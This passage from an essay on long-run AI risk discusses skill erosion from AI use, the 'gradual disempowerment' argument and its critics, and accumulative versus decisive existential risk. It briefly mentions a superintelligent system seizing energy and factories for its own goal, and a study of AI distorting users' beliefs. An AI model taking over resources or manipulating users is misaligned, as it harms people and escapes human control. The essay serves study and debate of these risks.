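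This study was not a randomised trial, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, which is 74% more than before, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. Such software generally raises detection in randomised trials, so a fall in both groups suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too.

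Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit they could perhaps drop within weeks. The researchers did not take the software away and test the doctors again, so nobody knows whether they had lost a skill or picked up a habit.

Beginners may be more at risk, because they may never learn the skill at all. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant, which barely saved them any time. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The quiz came right after the task, so it is weak evidence of what either group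 knew a year later.

The evidence on how well experts keep their skills is better in aviation, which automated earlier. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even those who rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as tracking the aircraft's position without the map display.

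A profession can recover a skill as long as enough people can still teach it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in 1998, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the course back in 2015 because of fears that an enemy could jam the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, so the knowledge had not been lost.

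Suppose a country has 800 specialists who can work without AI, 20 of them retire each year, and none of their replacements learns to do so. After 20 years, 400 are left. If every specialist, including the newly trained, then trains one colleague every three years, the country is back to 800 in three years. If the country waits until only 50 are left, after about 37 years, recovery takes 12 years. If it waits until nobody is left, it has to reinvent the skill, as the United States had to reinvent Fogbank.

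People can start losing skills before AI can do the work well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for when firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. If the AI then turns out worse than expected, there may be too few people with the skills to do the work.

People have always given up skills, such as saddling a horse, usually without harm. Under the working definition, a lost skill matters only if an essential function depends on it when the machines fail. That is a reason to preserve the skills needed for bowel examinations and for manual control of water supplies, but hardly a reason to worry about every task that AI takes over.

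### How institutions could stop needing people

The main argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* goes well beyond individual skills. It has roughly six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
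3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that hurt people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when a company spends its profits on political influence.
6. If all of them drift the same way, people eventually can't command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable to feed themselves.

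Competition can push firms and governments to replace people with AI, even if no AI plots against anyone. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a government that keeps human soldiers and officials fears falling behind its rivals.

AI could permanently weaken people's bargaining power with their governments. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and that this share has been stable for over a century. Governments depend on those workers for taxes, and on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey or turn up. Suppose workers who produce 60% of a government's revenue strike for pensions that would cost 10% of it. The government is better off paying. If AI produced almost everything and a strike threatened only 5% of revenue, the government would be better off refusing. It would refuse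 a law to restore the workers' bargaining power for the same reason, so the loss could be irreversible.

Remedies can make people more dependent. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they rely on the government for that income when it no longer needs them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a theorem that an AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. It also gives an example from biology. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, which are descended from bacteria and supply the cells with energy. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. The paper allows that people would still be safe under laws that remained binding after people lost their leverage, but someone would have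 to explain what makes such laws binding.

The closest real evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists have long argued that governments with oil money rely less on taxes and so listen less to their citizens, but the record is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed many countries over long periods, found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. This suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the need that created them. But even an oil state needs people to run its offices and staff its army, so no country has yet provided a full test of the argument.

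There is even less evidence from the use of AI itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. It found a severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. These are effects on individuals, and the paper describes the loss of influence over whole institutions as more permanent and structural.

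### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts the economic part of the gradual disempowerment argument. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he accepts that people would stop earning wages, but says some would still own companies, land and computers. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. He expects a small number of people to end up with power. If developers have made AI do what its users want, he can't see how the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would all lose control. He guesses that such a loss of control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

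One reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings today can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on shares would have no income if the government seized them. Davidson is probably right that some people would stay powerful for longer than others. But this matters less for the irreversibility clause than it seems, because most people would be equally unable to reverse either outcome.

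Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the story leaves out resistance. Past technologies provoked revolts, such as the machine-breaking by English textile workers in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička expects AI to do the same, and cites the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on its use. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union, which protects workers more, may absorb the shock better than the United States.

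The screenwriters' success fits both views. They resisted, and they won because the studios still needed them. If a studio could make the same films without writers, a strike would cost it nothing. So we can expect resistance to make the change less smooth, but we have less reason to expect it to succeed if people wait too long. The differences between countries may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that hold back from AI will lose ground to those that don't.

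Davidson also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, with better knowledge than we have now and with AI's help. This is the strongest reason for calm, but it holds only while people still have leverage, so they need to know how quickly they are losing it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, its share of major corporate decisions, and how much elections still change what governments do. The lack of large effects on employment so far suggests that the most damaging part of the process has hardly begun.

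### Damage that builds up slowly

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis. For example, a superintelligent system might seize the world's energy and factories to pursue its own goal. She contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

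Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way into larger networks, governments watch everyone, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people believe whatever rumours suit them, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. If society hadn't already been weakened, the same attack would have caused serious but temporary harm.

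How much damage accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. Each year AI causes 3 points of damage, and people repair 10% of whatever is missing. Resilience falls until it settles at 70, where repairs match the damage. If people repair only 5% a year, because they trust each other less or have fewer skilled workers, it settles at 40. The society could survive a shock of 50 points at 70 but not at 40, even though AI causes the same damage each year in both cases.

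Much of Kasirzadeh's argument depends on the assumption that society becomes worse at correcting itself. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes the feedbacks that make things worse but omits those that improve them. For example, people who notice the damage may start to repair more of it. Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog that stays in slowly heating water, although real frogs jump out.

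She also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent, since earlier civilisations fell and others followed. She argues that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but connections also carry help and vaccines. It is also an awkward example of permanence, because by 2021 the world economy was already larger than before the pandemic.

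Slow erosion is hard to tell from ordinary change while it is happening. Newspapers close and people change jobs in ordinary times too, and older people have long said that nobody trusts anyone any more. A fall in trust or employment is therefore weak evidence of erosion by itself. It would be stronger evidence if society were also recovering more slowly from shocks of similar size, since the speed of recovery separates the two cases in the example.

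Researchers would also need a comparison group. Suppose hospitals that rely heavily on AI needed 4 hours to switch to manual work in 2024 and 10 hours in 2028, while hospitals that hardly use AI went from 4 hours to 7. Something other than AI, such as a shortage of nurses, would then explain half of the extra 6 hours. AI might have caused the other 3, if the two groups were otherwise alike. A gap that closed once staff had learned the new system would be a temporary effect of the change, while one that kept growing for years would suggest that the hospitals' ability to switch was eroding.

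Kasirzadeh calls for this kind of monitoring, with thresholds and early warnings, but leaves setting the thresholds to later work. Unless someone sets them in advance, people can later cite almost any bad decade as evidence for the hypothesis.

### What keeps reversal possible

The easiest way to keep a skill is to keep using it occasionally. Suppose that AI raises the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma from 30% to 36%. If doctors do one examination in ten without AI, the average falls to 35.4%, so they miss adenomas in 6 more patients out of every 1,000 than if they always used it. Nobody yet knows whether one in ten is enough practice. Doctors could avoid the extra misses by practising on recorded examinations, or by looking first without the software and then switching it on for a second look. Trainees probably need to learn without AI before they learn with it.

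Alternative suppliers help only if they don't share the same weakness. The cryptographers on the review group recommended combining methods built on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. They also asked NIST to standardise more varied methods, even if they are less efficient. Similarly, a hospital that buys two diagnostic tools still depends on one supplier if both run on the same model. The permanence of published weights is useful here, since a hospital that keeps its own copy of an open model can go on using it if the company that made it closes or raises its prices.

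A fallback procedure is of little use until someone has tried it. In May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the Irish public health service's computer system, and staff went back to pen and paper. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but the health service needed four months to recover all its servers. A drill could have shown beforehand which clinics could work on paper and for how long. A drill for AI could be as simple as switching a system off for a day, with little notice to staff, and measuring how much work still gets done.

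None of this protects people's influence over institutions, because a government can run drills well and still have no reason to listen to anyone. To protect that influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will work to get round it. A rule that takes 1% of a firm's profits may last for decades, but a firm that loses 40% has both a strong reason and the money to try to get rid of the rule.
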